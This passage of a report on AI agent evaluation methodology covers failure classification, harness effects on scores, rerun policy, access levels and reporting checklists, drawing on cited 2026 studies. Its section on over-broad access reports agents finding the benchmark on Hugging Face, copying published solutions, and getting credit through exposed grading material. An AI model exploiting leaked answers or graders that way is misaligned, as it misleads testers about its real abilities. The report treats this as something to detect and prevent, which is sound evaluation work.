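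*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) gave models long programming tasks and sorted the failures by type. Its tool-use category covers incorrect use of available tools. In this report's terms, most of these cases are probably tool-use failures rather than access failures caused by missing tools, because engineers built each environment by hand and the team ran the reference solution several times to check that it passed. The runs analysed were limited to 50 turns and $2, so some may have ended before the agent could correct a bad call.

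The other study, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), covers 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks. The researchers used language models to search the logs from four of them, which involved reproducing research papers, answering questions from the web, scientific programming and airline customer service. A search like this can show that a tool error occurred in a failed run, but not that the error caused the failure. The two studies' log analyses cover only five benchmarks in total, which is weak evidence for a claim about "many" evaluations.

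Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking how often a behaviour appears in successful runs as well as failed ones. Suppose tool errors occur in 60 of 100 failed runs, but also in 50 of 100 successful runs, which recovered from them. The success rate would be 45% with an error (50 of 110) and 56% without one (50 of 90). Even that gap might not be due to the errors, because hard tasks tend to produce more errors and more failures.

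Changing the environment gives better evidence. Kirgis and colleagues report that Transluce, an AI research group, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

### Six questions about one failed run

A tester can classify most failed runs by asking six questions in order:

1. *Did the apparatus work?* The tester looks for sandbox crashes, provider outages and rate limits, and checks that the grader actually ran. If one of these ended the run, it is an infrastructure failure.
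2. *Was the necessary action permitted?* If the rules blocked every route to the data, it is an access failure.
3. *Did the model make a correct call?* If not, it is a tool-use failure.
4. *Did complete data come back?* If not, it is an access failure when a length limit removed something that no further call could have recovered, and a tool-use failure when the model's own filter removed it.
5. *Did the model use the data correctly?* If not, it is a reasoning failure.
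6. *Was the grading right?* If the answer was correct, the grader made an error. If nobody could complete the task as written, the task is broken.

The tester labels each failed run by the first problem the run did not recover from. If the model mistypes an address and corrects it on the next call, the typing error did not cause the failure. If the final answer is right, the model has not failed, and the tester can go straight to the sixth question.

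An error code may narrow down the cause of a failure without identifying it, and the model's own explanation is not reliable evidence. Some logs don't contain enough information to classify the failure, so the tester also needs a category for unclear cases.

Here are three invented records for the question about which region sold the most and how much all three regions sold in total. The fetch tool worked in each case, and the grader gave each answer zero because it did not match "West, 1,290".

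```
RECORD A
  tools:    python (no network), web_fetch
  calls:    python download of shop.example/sales, 3 times
  results:  "network unreachable", 3 times
  answer:   "I couldn't open the page."
```

RECORD B
  tools:    web_fetch, with a length limit set by the developer
  call:     web_fetch shop.example/sales
  result:   heading, North row, South row
  answer:   "North sold the most, and the total is 685."

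RECORD C
  tools:    web_fetch
  calls:    web_fetch shop.example/sale, then shop.example/sales
  results:  "page not found", then the full table
  answer:   "West sold the most, and the total is $1.29 million."
```

Record A is a tool-use failure despite the blocked downloads, because the model never called the working fetch tool.

Record B is an access failure because the developer's length limit removed the West row and the model couldn't raise the limit. The question mentioned three regions, so the model should also have warned that one was missing. The tester can record the lack of a warning as a second fault. A warning would have made the answer more useful but could not have supplied the West figures.

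In Record C, the model recovered from its mistyped address. The page gives sales in thousands of dollars, so $1.29 million is the right total. The grader rejected this answer because the number was not in the required form, so the failure is a grading error.

### Two other ways to assign blame

Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026), in *Context2Agent Bench*, use a similar sequence. In their test, one AI agent, the builder, reads a company's documents and writes a second agent to handle customer support. When a support ticket fails, software assigns the blame to the first of these causes that applies:

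1. The infrastructure failed, for example because a provider stalled for more than 90 seconds. The team repeats these runs and doesn't count them as failures.
2. The support agent won't start, or it exceeds a limit on prompt length.
3. The support agent lacks a company rule that it needed.
4. It has the rule but never got a necessary detail from the customer.
5. It crashed or ran out of time during the ticket.
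6. It had everything it needed and still produced the wrong outcome.

Both procedures check the apparatus first, then whether information was missing, and only then whether the model misused the information it had. This order matters when a run has two faults. If the support agent lacked a rule and also forgot to ask for a booking number, the failure counts only against the builder, so the later categories may undercount the support agent's mistakes.

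The result also depends on what counts as having a rule. Some of the support agents kept all the company's original documents on disk and searched them with shell commands. They had almost no missing-rule failures, because every rule was in a file. If such an agent never opened the right file, that would count as a tool-use failure under the six questions above. In *Context2Agent Bench*, it could fall into the last category, along with cases where the agent read the rule and misapplied it.

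Devanathan and colleagues have no category for grading errors. They tried to remove those errors in advance by having a scripted agent solve every ticket and checking that the grader rejected deliberately altered outcomes.

*Model or Harness* classifies failures by where a fix is needed. It lists 41 failure modes and assigns each to a connection between two components, such as the model and its tools, and to the side at fault. Record A would probably belong to the connection between model and tools, with the model at fault. The fault would lie with the harness in Record B and with the grader in Record C. A developer can use this classification to decide whether to train the model, change the harness or fix the test.

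An access failure may not need repair. If an administrator has turned off the network to prevent leaks, the block is working as intended. It is therefore useful to keep access failures separate from harness faults.

### How much can wrong labels change a score?

Infrastructure failures can be common enough to change a score greatly. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents complete by typing computer commands. They excluded about 27% of the original runs from their failure analysis because of problems such as sandbox crashes, login errors and provider interruptions. Suppose 270 of a model's 1,000 runs failed in this way and the model passed half of the other 730. It would score 50% on the runs that worked, but 36.5% if the tester counted those 270 as wrong answers.

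A wrong label can also make a model look as if it broke the rules. In Amar (2026), *MANGO Arena*, each of four agents runs a company in a supply chain and decides how much to order. When a call to a model failed, the software placed an order for zero units and logged a rule violation. This happened in 22 of 288 decisions for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 8 of 288 for GPT-6 Luna. GLM 5.3 Flash had no failed calls and seven real violations, so it appeared to have the best record of the three. After Amar reran the other two and counted failed calls separately, each had only one real violation, which left GLM with the worst record. The counts are too small to show that GLM is more likely to break rules.

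Grading errors usually affect fewer runs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 recorded failures from five tests of agents that operate websites and desktop programs. They found 16 grading errors (10.7%), 7 broken tasks and 5 unclear cases, which left 122 real failures. Grading errors ranged from 5 of 23 failures on WebArena, a web test, to none of 24 on WorkArena, which uses business software. At the overall rate of 10.7%, an agent that scored 40% would have a corrected score of about 46%.

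That correction can only raise scores, because Dong and colleagues checked failures but not successes. Graders can also pass wrong answers. On one Terminal-Bench task about document formatting, a broken environment left the grader with no correct result to compare against. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired the environment, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

When every agent fails a task in the same way, the grader may be wrong and is worth checking. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) describes a task in which three agents had to find the faulty section of a power network. All three chose the same section, but the grader had a different one as the correct answer because of an error in its code. The reference solution used the same code, so it didn't reveal the error. On a different task, though, all the agents made the same mistake and the grader was right.

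### When the grader loses its own tools

The largest change in scores came from a fault in the grader's access to tools. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) regraded saved runs from τ²-bench, a customer-service test. The grader repeats the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment and checks the outcome. Some tools in the telecom tasks belong to the customer, but in "solo" runs there is no simulated customer, and the agent uses those tools itself.

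The regrading software identified solo runs by checking for one agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the software rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools. Every recorded call to one of those tools then returned a "not found" message. The software gave warnings but carried on, and the four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. A file from the agent with the recognised name kept its original score, which shows that the name check caused the fall.

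None of the agents had changed, but a tester who read only the regrading log would have seen repeated calls to tools that didn't exist and might have concluded that the agents had invented them.

Liu found two other problems on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard's general-purpose agent often ended airline conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader. The grader ran in only 51% of its conversations, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. On the 41 tasks that used the airline's database, grading every conversation raised the agent's accuracy from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with an agent built for the test.

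The second problem affects failure classification because the leaderboard saved the grader's actions in these logs as if the agent had taken them. The grader had carried out these reference actions in the agent's environment to work out the correct outcome. They appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent made no tool calls but the log shows the complete correct sequence, so a tester using the six questions would wrongly conclude that the agent had made the right calls. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed both problems and added warnings, but the saved records were unchanged as of November 2026.

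### Which runs should a tester repeat?

Trashchenkov's rule is to repeat a run only if the infrastructure failed. If the infrastructure worked and the agent gave a poor answer or none, the result stands. An answer in the wrong format also counts as an ordinary failure. The benchmark records how many attempts each result took and why the earlier ones failed, and it reports scores both with and without the repeats.

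Rerunning tasks that failed because of the model's own errors gives it extra chances that a user might not have. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt. If the tester reruns every failed task once, the expected score is 1 − 0.4² = 84%. With up to two reruns, it is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%. The score rises only because it now measures whether the model can succeed at least once in three attempts. The effect is smaller if the model tends to fail the same tasks each time, and it disappears if each task always has the same outcome.

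Repeating crashed runs doesn't cause this problem if the crashes are unrelated to the model. If 10% of attempts crash at random, the same model scores 0.9 × 60% = 54% without repeats. With up to two repeats after a crash, nearly every task gets a working attempt, and the score rises to 59.9%. A user of this unreliable service would get the 54%, but 59.9% is a better estimate of how the model performs when the service works.

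Leaving out crashed runs may seem equally fair, but it can bias the score if crashes are more common on some tasks. Suppose a test has 100 short tasks and 100 long ones, and the model would solve 90 of the short ones and 40 of the long ones, or 65% overall. Longer runs have more time to crash, and 50 of the long tasks do. If the crashes are otherwise random, the model solves about 20 of the remaining 50. The tester could then report three different scores:

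| Treatment of the 50 crashes | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 110 of 150, or 73% |
| Count them as wrong | 110 of 200, or 55% |
| Repeat them until they finish | About 130 of 200, or 65% |

Only rerunning the crashed tasks recovers the correct score. If the sandbox keeps crashing on them, the tester can give a range. The model solved 110 of the 200 tasks and could have solved anywhere from none to all of the 50 that crashed, so its score lies between 55% and 80%.

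### Timeouts and other mixed cases

Some failures have two causes, and fixing either one would have prevented them. Suppose a run has a time limit of 600 seconds. A tool that normally takes 10 seconds per call is taking 90, and the model makes seven calls, three of which needlessly repeat earlier ones. The calls take 630 seconds, so the run fails. Without the three repeats, the calls would have taken 360 seconds, and at the tool's normal speed, all seven would have taken 70.

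It is better to record both the agent and the slow tool as causes than to rely on a fixed threshold. A threshold would make the labels consistent, but if the 90-second rule in *Context2Agent Bench* applied to tools as well as model providers, the failure would be attributed entirely to the agent. No single call took longer than 90 seconds, even though the tool was nine times slower than usual. The tester can also replay the seven calls at normal speed and let the model continue from there, without giving it a completely new attempt.

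Timeouts are too common to treat as a minor category. In Buchanan and colleagues' analysis, timeouts accounted for more than half of all failed runs. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code, though the two harnesses ran different models. Suppose two agents each passed 50 of 100 runs, and timeouts made up 18% of the first agent's failures and 68% of the second's. Excluding timeouts would raise the first agent's score to 55% (50 of 91) and the second's to 76% (50 of 66).

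A timeout can mean that an agent is slow rather than unable to do the task. Buchanan and colleagues kept timeouts in their results and graded whatever the agent had completed, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed. With the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with a simpler one called Terminus-2, but most of that gap disappeared when both had up to 32 times as long.

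A model can also cause what looks like an infrastructure failure. If it writes a program that uses up all the sandbox's memory, the sandbox crashes, but a better program might have worked. One way to classify the crash is to check how much memory the reference solution needs. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired tasks with tight resource limits, they allowed at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader had used. If the sandbox has that much memory and the model's program still crashes it, the tester should usually count the crash as a tool-use failure. If the reference solution also crashes the sandbox, the tester should count it as an infrastructure failure.

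*MANGO Arena* includes a case that is harder to classify. In its second round, seven DeepSeek calls each used their entire 12,000-token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. Amar counted these with the failed calls, separately from the model's decisions. This correctly keeps them out of the count of rule violations, because the model never chose to order zero units. But under Trashchenkov's rule the tester shouldn't repeat the calls, because the service was working and the model failed to answer. They should therefore count toward the model's failure rate.

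### How far do reviewers agree?

Reviewers agree fairly well on whether a recorded failure was real, and less well on its cause. Dong and colleagues had two language models label all 150 runs. The models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of them, but most of the failures were real, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

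Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.71 for these verdicts, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 75% of runs. When the models had to identify what the agent had done wrong, kappa fell to 0.41.

Two groups of human reviewers also disagreed, reaching a kappa of 0.59 on the verdicts for 104 of the runs. This set included every run on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, so it was harder than average. On these same runs, the share of failures that reviewers blamed on the grader or the task ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one human group. Two testers who each rely on a single reviewer could therefore report rates from the same logs that differ by more than a factor of two.

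Other studies report higher agreement. The best model in *Model or Harness* reached a kappa of 0.76 against human labels. Two coding agents reached 0.80 when Buchanan and colleagues asked them to classify defects in Terminal-Bench tasks. But two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. The tasks that the full Terminal-Bench workflow flagged matched the final list of repairs less closely. Of the flagged tasks, 57.1% were on that list, and the workflow flagged 71.4% of the tasks on the list.

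Model reviewers may also flag too many tasks as faulty. Kirgis and colleagues checked 50 airline tasks by hand and found problems in 25. GPT-5 flagged 23 of those 25, but also 12 tasks that they considered sound, so removing every flagged task would have unnecessarily cut almost a quarter of the test. Amazon researchers who separately checked the tasks by hand agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50, so the human labels aren't certain either.

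Requiring evidence for each label can prevent some mistakes. In *Context2Agent Bench*, a model that says a support agent has a certain rule must quote the rule from the agent's files, and software rejects the claim if the quotation isn't there. This catches invented quotations, but the model can still misread a real one.

Reviewers also need complete logs. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one model found 8 grading errors instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

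## How much access should an evaluation grant, and what should it report?

In the invented test of 200 sales questions, one model got 90% right with the data pasted in, 60% when it could search freely and 35% under the company's real permissions. All three scores are accurate, so even a tester who has classified every failure correctly still has to choose which score to report, based on what someone wants to know.

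### What is the most the model could do?

To find out what a model can do, a tester should remove every obstacle that isn't part of the task. This means giving the model network access (simulated if the task is dangerous), supplying logins, and turning off filters that would block its answers. The tester should also provide the best tools available and adapt the harness to the model.

The token budget should be large enough that increasing it no longer raises the score. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It plots the average number of steps a model completes against the tokens it has used, up to 100 million, which shows whether the model was still making progress when the test ended. But Kapoor and colleagues found that raising a model's reasoning effort lowered its accuracy more often than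 not, so testers should try several settings, not only the highest.

The resulting score is a lower limit on what the model can do, not an upper limit, because someone may soon build a better harness.

### What does the product do for its users?

To measure what a product's users can get from the model, the tester should use the same model version, standing instructions, tools, network rules and limits that users have. If the product waits for a person to approve each fetch, the test needs a person or a script that responds as users would. If the product allows only three fetches, the test should too, even if a fourth would often return the answer.

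Users may also help the model as it works. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents configure software to run reliably on servers. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 72% of 25 tasks alone, and 92% when a practising engineer directed it. The difference is only five tasks, and only one engineer took part, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Still, a test without people may underrate a product that people supervise.

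A score of 35% on the company's account doesn't show that the model is bad at finding sales figures. It doesn't predict the score on another company's account either, unless the settings there are similar.

### Which of two models is better?

To compare models, the tester should change only the model and keep the tasks, tools, permissions, budget and grader the same. Testers seldom do this in published comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues looked at earlier results on their nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested at least four of their models in the same harness.

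Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, call this an identification problem. If two models get different scores in different set-ups, the difference may come from the models, their harnesses or their environments, and the scores alone can't show which. Let S(A, 1) be Model A's score in set-up 1, where a set-up is a harness together with its environment. Then

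S(A, 1) − S(B, 2) = [S(A, 1) − S(B, 1)] + [S(B, 1) − S(B, 2)].

The first bracket is the difference between the two models' scores in set-up 1. The second is how much Model B's score changes when it moves from set-up 2 to set-up 1. Suppose Model A scores 70% in set-up 1 and Model B scores 60% in set-up 2. If Model B would have scored 72% in set-up 1, Model A's 10-point lead consists of −2 points from the model and +12 from the set-up. Calculating this split requires running Model B again in set-up 1.

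Many parts of a set-up can affect the score. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a model writes a tool call with a stray comma, which a strict harness rejects and a lenient one repairs. When the context window fills up, one harness may drop the oldest messages and another may summarise them. One test of tool calling gives the model about 200 words of instructions, while smolagents, a general-purpose harness, gives it about 2,000, including worked examples and a planning procedure. The choice of provider can also matter, because Microsoft's Azure service may block a prompt that OpenAI's own service accepts.

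### Five models in three harnesses

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much the harness matters. GAIA is a test for general assistants whose questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models 139 of its questions in each of three harnesses, with three attempts per question:

- *Plain loop:* the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools.
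- *Planner, actor and rater:* the model plays three roles. The planner suggests steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater checks the answer and can ask for more work.
- *Plan, then execute:* the model writes a full plan without tools, and then starts afresh with the plan and the tools.

These are the results on the 86 harder questions, leaving out runs that ended because of a software fault:

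| | Plain loop | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |

A different model comes first in each column. The leads are only 4 to 7 points, which may be due to chance with 86 questions, but some differences within rows are much larger. Opus gained 28 points when it moved from the plain loop to the planner, actor and rater.

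That headline gain may not come from the harness's structure, because the plain loop also had different tools, with a full web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor. The other two harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them is a fairer test of structure. Opus's scores in those two differ by only about 1 point, but Haiku scored 26 points lower with "plan, then execute" and Gemini scored 11 points higher. Haiku's and Gemini's results are better evidence that the same harness can help one model and hurt another.

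Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. All the models ran with their reasoning modes off, so the gaps might differ in normal use.

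The software fault shows how a harness and a tool can interfere with each other. In the affected runs, the harness had removed earlier messages to save space, and with them some of the addresses that Anthropic's fetch rule requires. The fetch tool then returned an error code that Anthropic's published software library didn't yet recognise. The error was linked to 314 failed runs, all using Claude models. Counting these runs as wrong answers lowers Opus's score with the planner, actor and rater from 83.7% to 69.8%, below GPT-5.5's. But excluding them may inflate the Claude models' scores if the fault was more common on difficult questions.

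### A common harness or each model's best?

Zhu and colleagues want testers to compare models in one shared harness. They compare this to testing two wings in the same wind tunnel rather than on different aircraft. They suggest smolagents as a neutral starting point, with numbered versions so that nobody compares scores from different releases. They don't recommend a commercial product such as Claude Code because its developer has designed it around its own models, so a rival model's score would partly measure how well it works with software built for other models.

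However, a harness from a neutral source can still suit some models better than others. Starace's plain loop was the standard one in a public library of tests, and GPT-5.5 scored 21 points higher than Opus with it. When each model used its best harness, Opus scored 1.5 points higher. A tester who used only the shared loop would have run a properly controlled experiment but reached a misleading conclusion about which model could do more.

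This is the main argument for using each model's best harness. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes the same argument about prompts. If a prompt works badly with a model, the result is weak evidence of what the model could do with a suitable one.

With this approach, testers may put more work into one model than another. Starace mentions that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and less on the others. Trying more harnesses can raise a model's reported score even if none of them is better. Suppose two models would each score 70% in every harness, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the tester tries ten harnesses with one model and two with the other, and reports the best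 result for each, the expected scores are about 76% and 72%. To avoid this, the tester can choose each model's harness using practice tasks, then report the model's score on new ones. Both models should also get the same amount of tuning.

The right harness depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. A company that wants to replace the model inside its existing assistant should test the candidates in that assistant's harness. If it is choosing between complete products, it should test each model in the harness that comes with it. Researchers who want to make a general claim about two models need to test both in several harnesses, because a result in one may not hold in another. Starace points out that running even one alternative harness can show whether a score is fragile.

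### When the model can reach too much

Too much access can make a score misleadingly high. If a tester publishes the 200 sales questions with an answer file, a model with web access may find "West, 1,290" in that file and never open the company's page. The answer would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the model can find and add up sales figures.

This happens with real tests. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching for the test itself on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many public datasets. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked six medical tests for such leaks. It focused on Tongyi DeepResearch, whose searches the researchers could inspect in full. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the agent came across a page containing both the question and its answer. It answered about 97%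 of those questions correctly.

The effect on the overall score was much smaller. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on biology and chemistry questions from a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam. A leak raises the score only if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong, and on easy tests the model would usually have got it right anyway. The estimate assumes that questions with and without leaks are equally difficult, which may not be true.

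Grading material that the model can read or change causes the same problem. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 runs for shortcuts of this kind. They look for three things in each run: the test exposed something it shouldn't have, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opened a hidden file but didn't use its contents doesn't count. An empty submission that got full marks does, even though the agent did nothing clever, because the score is still wrong. They measure the damage as

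gap = score with the shortcut − score without it.

In the five cases where the researchers could make this comparison, the gap was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These cases are too few and too varied to give a typical figure. The share of runs with a misleading score ranged from 0% to 67% across tests, and for five tests they had picked out suspicious runs beforehand.

The 67% comes from successful runs on Frontier Science, a set of science problems. In most of the misleading runs, the agent had found the paper that the problem came from and copied its solution. Whether this is cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure. Someone who asks an assistant for a solution may be happy to get a published one, but a tester who wants to know whether the model can solve the problem independently has to block access to the paper.

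Turning off the network would remove these leaks but also make it impossible to test search. It is usually better to write new questions, keep the answers and grader on a machine the model can't reach, and check the logs for leaked answers afterwards. Wang and colleagues recommend similar measures. A fixed document collection, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, also works if it leaves out the test.

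### What a low score says about safety

Zhu and colleagues compare a controlled test to a written exam, and argue that a candidate who fails is unlikely to succeed in practice. This assumption is risky when the test is meant to show that a model is safe, because an agent that fails in one harness may succeed in another, and outsiders can try as many harnesses as they like.

Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with little effort to bring out its best performance, and 62.2% with more effort. Suppose a developer had decided to add safeguards to any model that solved at least half of a set of dangerous tasks. With scores like these, the developer would have added safeguards after the second test but not after the first.

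A low score under tight access can still show that a product is harmless as long as the restrictions hold. But if the developer later adds a web browser, that evidence no longer covers the product. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend auditing any decision that expands a system's affordances, such as releasing it to more people, connecting it to new tools or loosening its guardrails. They want developers to release a system in stages, starting with trusted evaluators, and to pass an audit before each new stage. Even new standing instructions may justify another audit, because a model might be unable to use a particular hacking program until someone puts the program's manual in its instructions.

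Auditing every change on every customer's account would be impractical, and Sharkey and colleagues say the amount of auditing should be proportional to a system's capabilities and affordances. Testing a model before release with the widest access anyone is likely to give it can limit the work, because later changes within that range would need much less scrutiny. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, calls for testing with the widest range of access, because anyone who downloads them can add tools the developer never considered.

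Generous access can also lead readers to overestimate the present danger, unless the tester discloses that access. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the whole attack on "The Last Ones", in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI discloses that attacks on its simulated networks start once the attacker has initial network access, and that the networks lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. The result is strong evidence of what the model can do under those conditions, but it doesn't show that the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

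### Official guidance

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the elicitation requirements in an appendix to the EU's Code of Practice. Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance, and companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art methods for it. These include adjusting the harness, tools, prompts, rate limits and computing budget, and training the model further. The methods must also reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers.

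Under the code, elicitation should match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. These may require different tests, because a skilled attacker would probably build a better harness than an ordinary customer has. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission.

NIST, the US standards agency, has published draft guidance that is also voluntary. It announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers language models and agents, and sets out practices for choosing a test, running it and reporting the results.

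The International Network, whose members include the EU and the US, based its July 2026 guidance partly on that draft. The guidance says that grading should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings need to be the same only for some purposes. To find out what a model can do, a tester may have to adapt them to that model. To predict performance in a particular application, the tester should use a test that resembles it. The guidance warns that poor elicitation can make a model look weaker than it is, and that excessive tuning to one test can also distort the result. It therefore asks testers to record each change they make, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

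This advice is mainly about tests without tools. The network excludes agents from its scope, although it says many of the same practices apply. It refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents for advice on harnesses and sandboxes.

### What to report

An evaluation should report enough detail for readers to tell what the model could reach and which conclusions the score supports. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a template that describes the model, the harness and the surrounding "world" separately, each under four headings: identity, policy, budget and trace. The paper applies the template to public claims that AI had solved open mathematical problems, and finds that the reports left out information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its environment.

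A shorter list is enough for most tests:

1. The question that the test is supposed to answer.
2. The model's version, its provider, its reasoning setting and the dates of the runs. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the model behind a name without notice.
3. The harness, its version, its instructions and any tuning.
4. The tools, network rules, logins and approvals, and any safeguards that the tester turned off.
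5. The information and access that the model had at the start.
6. The limits on calls, time and tokens, and the share of runs that reached them.
7. The number of tasks and runs, the evidence that each task is possible, and the treatment of crashed runs.
8. The score with its margin of error, and a score under at least one other set of access conditions.
9. The checks for leaked answers and what they found.

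*FDE-Bench* shows that a published test can include most of this. Ding and colleagues gave seven models the same instructions and the same four tools: a command line, a file reader, a file writer and a way to submit the answer. The agents could reach only software registries, through a server that logged every request. Each task had limits of 35 to 55 tool calls, 20 to 35 minutes and 200,000 output tokens. The researchers did no tuning for individual models. They disclose that they ran each model only once per task, so their results can't show how much scores vary between runs.

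Here is the list filled in for the invented sales test:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the company's assistant answer staff questions about sales correctly? |
| Model | Model M, version 3, from its developer's own service; medium reasoning; 1–3 December 2026 |
| Harness | The company's assistant, version 2.1, with its normal instructions and no tuning for the test |
| Tools and rules | Search and fetch; the company's list of allowed sites; no logins; automatic approval; normal safeguards on |
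| Starting point | The question only, with no link and no data |
| Limits | 30 tool calls and 10 minutes per task; 8 of 200 runs reached a limit |
| Tasks and runs | 200 tasks, one run each; a script solved all 200 with full permissions; the tester repeated 5 runs after sandbox crashes |
| Score | 70 of 200 correct, or 35% (95% confidence interval: 29% to 42%) |
| Other conditions | 60% with full permissions; 90% with the data pasted in |
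| Leak checks | New, unpublished questions; answers on a separate machine; no sign of them in the logs |

The company can conclude that its assistant now answers roughly a third of such questions correctly, and that its access rules account for a large part of the shortfall. It can't conclude that 60% is the most the model could achieve, because the tester didn't try another harness or a larger budget. If an administrator adds more sites to the allowed list, the 35% figure will be out of date, and the tester will need to rerun the 200 tasks under the new rules.
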